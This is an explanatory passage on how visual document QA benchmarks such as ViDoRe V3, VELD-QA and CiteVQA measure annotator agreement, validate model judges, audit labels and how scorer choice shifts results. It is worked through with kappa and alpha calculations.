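For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a page is relevant, the simplest measure is the share on which two annotators agree. This share can be high even if they are mostly guessing. Suppose two annotators each call 89 of 100 pages relevant. If they chose those pages at random, they would still agree on about 80 of the 100 (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

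kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 pages as relevant or irrelevant, and they would agree on 80 by chance. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5, which means they disagree half as often as expected by chance. If each had called 50 pages relevant, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

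Measured agreement on the page ratings in ViDoRe V3 depends heavily on the correction for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ordered ratings and more than two raters, was 0.469. Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.760. Loison and colleagues prefer AC2 because, they argue, the model had already removed most irrelevant pages, so nearly all the ratings fell on one side and alpha was misleadingly low.

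Their other results make this explanation doubtful. When they tested the filtering model on pages from an earlier benchmark, only 32% of the pages it let through were relevant. In the test of models' boxes, people had marked about 43% of the pages supplied. With that split, two people would agree by chance on about 51% of yes-or-no decisions, close to the minimum of 50%, so correcting for chance should not lower the score by an unusual amount. The true level of agreement may therefore be nearer to the lower figure. On the physics slides, agreement was poor by both measures, at 0.213 and 0.334.

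The final labels should be more reliable than one person's ratings, because a page counted as relevant only if two annotators, or an annotator and a reviewer, had marked it. However, a page that only one person noticed can be left out of the labels, and a retriever that finds it gets no credit.

### Checks on model judges

Three of the benchmarks tested their judges in quite different ways.

| Benchmark | Judge compared with | Sample | Result |
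|---|---|---|---|
| VELD-QA | a second model | 3,323 answers | weighted kappa 0.91 |
| ViDoRe V3 | itself, over five runs | one set of answers | alpha 0.91 |
| CiteVQA | human experts and a second model | 200 responses | average scores within 0.16 points out of 5 |

The VELD-QA judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Because two of the models under test were also Gemini models, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rescore a sample. The comparison showed no sign that the original judge was biased toward the Gemini models. The two judges gave the same score to 88.9% of the sampled answers and were at most one point apart on 99.0%.

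The kappa is quadratically weighted, so each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size. About 10.1% of the answers differed by one point and 1.0% by two, so the average squared difference was 0.101 × 1 + 0.010 × 4 = 0.141. A kappa of 0.91 means that this average is 9% of the value expected by chance. Weighting makes agreement look stronger when most disagreements are small. For example, a sample with 55% correct, 15% partly correct and 30% incorrect answers would fit these figures, and its unweighted kappa would be about 0.81.

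Either value indicates good agreement, but both judges are models and can make the same mistakes. If a question asks for a number and its cause, and both judges give full marks to an answer that omits the cause, their agreement rises even though both are wrong. The task is also fairly easy because the judges compare an answer with a written reference without seeing the page. High agreement on this task is therefore not evidence that a model can judge whether a chart supports a claim.

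Loison and colleagues tested only whether their judge, GPT-5.2, scores consistently. Over five runs on the same answers, the average score was 72.09%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. A judge that made the same mistakes every time would also be consistent, so this test doesn't show whether the scores are correct. When they also regenerated the answers for two of the hardest collections, the standard deviation rose to 0.94 points, so a one-point lead there could easily be due to chance.

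CiteVQA is the only one of the three that compares its model judge with human experts. The experts scored 200 randomly chosen samples for two models, using the same 0-to-5 scale as the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B. For answers, the judge's averages were within 0.02 points of the experts'. For the relevance of citations, its averages were slightly higher, at 3.08 against the experts' 2.92 for GPT-5.4 and 4.12 against 4.03 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Friedman test, which checks whether some raters tend to score higher than others, found no significant differences.

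Raters can have equal averages and still disagree about individual responses. If experts gave four responses 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the judge gave them 1, 1, 5 and 5, both would average 3 and the test would find no difference. This matters for CiteVQA because its main score depends on whether each response reaches a 4. A kappa on those pass-or-fail decisions would test the judge much more directly. The judge's slightly generous relevance scores could matter too, since close to half of GPT-5.4's passes probably depended on the relevance score alone.

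### Checks on the labels

Human checks of labels vary just as much, and their percentages don't all measure the same thing. When human experts reviewed Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on which VRD-UQA questions had become unanswerable, Napolitano and colleagues found a precision of 96.97%, so about 3% of the questions could in fact be answered. That would be about 18 of the benchmark's 593 questions. A model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong, which could lower its accuracy by at most about 3 points. The best model falsely answered about 40% of the questions somewhere in the document, so bad labels can explain little of that. Precision covers only the questions Gemini accepted, so it doesn't show how many unanswerable questions Gemini wrongly rejected.

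Human reviewers adjusted 8% of the labels in Double-Bench. This figure is not directly comparable to VRD-UQA's 3%, because it counts errors that reviewers found and corrected, while the 3% estimates errors in the verdicts that VRD-UQA relies on. How many errors remain in Double-Bench's labels depends on what the reviewers missed.

The CiteVQA audit used ratings instead of corrections. The experts rated the reference answers 4.43 out of 5 and the evidence 4.91. The lower score for answers matters because the judge compares every model's response with those references.

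Reviewers checked every human-written question and answer in VELD-QA at least once. Sourati and colleagues do not calculate an accuracy figure from these reviews because the reviews covered a larger collection than the final benchmark. Without an error rate, it is hard to interpret the 9.2% of test questions that no model answered fully even with the gold pages. Some may have wrong reference answers, in which case better reading would not help models answer them.

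Human reference answers can be partly written by a model. In ViDoRe V3, annotators often gave incomplete or differing answers, so Qwen2.5-VL-32B merged them into one. A judge found that the merged answer matched at least one annotator's in 86.3% of cases. The researchers reviewed a sample of the remaining cases and preferred the merged answer in most of them, because it combined two partial answers or corrected an error.

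### The same system under two scorers

The scoring rule can change results even when everyone agrees on the labels. Giving half credit for partly correct answers, as VELD-QA does, would raise MDocAgent's score on Double-Bench from 64.5% to 70.8%.

A larger change appeared when Ak and colleagues reran SimpleDoc using each benchmark's official scorer, a fixed set of rules for comparing short answers. SimpleDoc's developers had used GPT-4.1 as a judge.

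| Benchmark | Published score | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 60.6 | 60.8 | +0.2 |
| LongDocURL | 72.3 | 63.4 | −8.9 |

On LongDocURL, SimpleDoc's published score of 72.3% would put it 6.4 points ahead of the Amazon agent, but in the rerun it scored 2.5 points below the agent. Ak and colleagues present the drop in SimpleDoc's score as a sign that model judges are more lenient than the official rules.

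The judge can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because the published system used two Qwen models and the rerun used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. If leniency were the only difference, the score on MMLongBench-Doc would probably have fallen too. The judge may have added five points on both benchmarks, while Sonnet did five points better than the Qwen models on one and four points worse on the other. Or the judge may have been lenient only on LongDocURL. The two pairs of scores fit either explanation.

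The official scorer can also misjudge answers. It compares short answers that Ak and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract, and an extraction error can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The scorer's rules may also reject a valid paraphrase that a judge would accept. To separate these effects, researchers would need to score one saved set of SimpleDoc's answers with both the official scorer and the judge, then have people mark a sample of the answers on which the two disagree.
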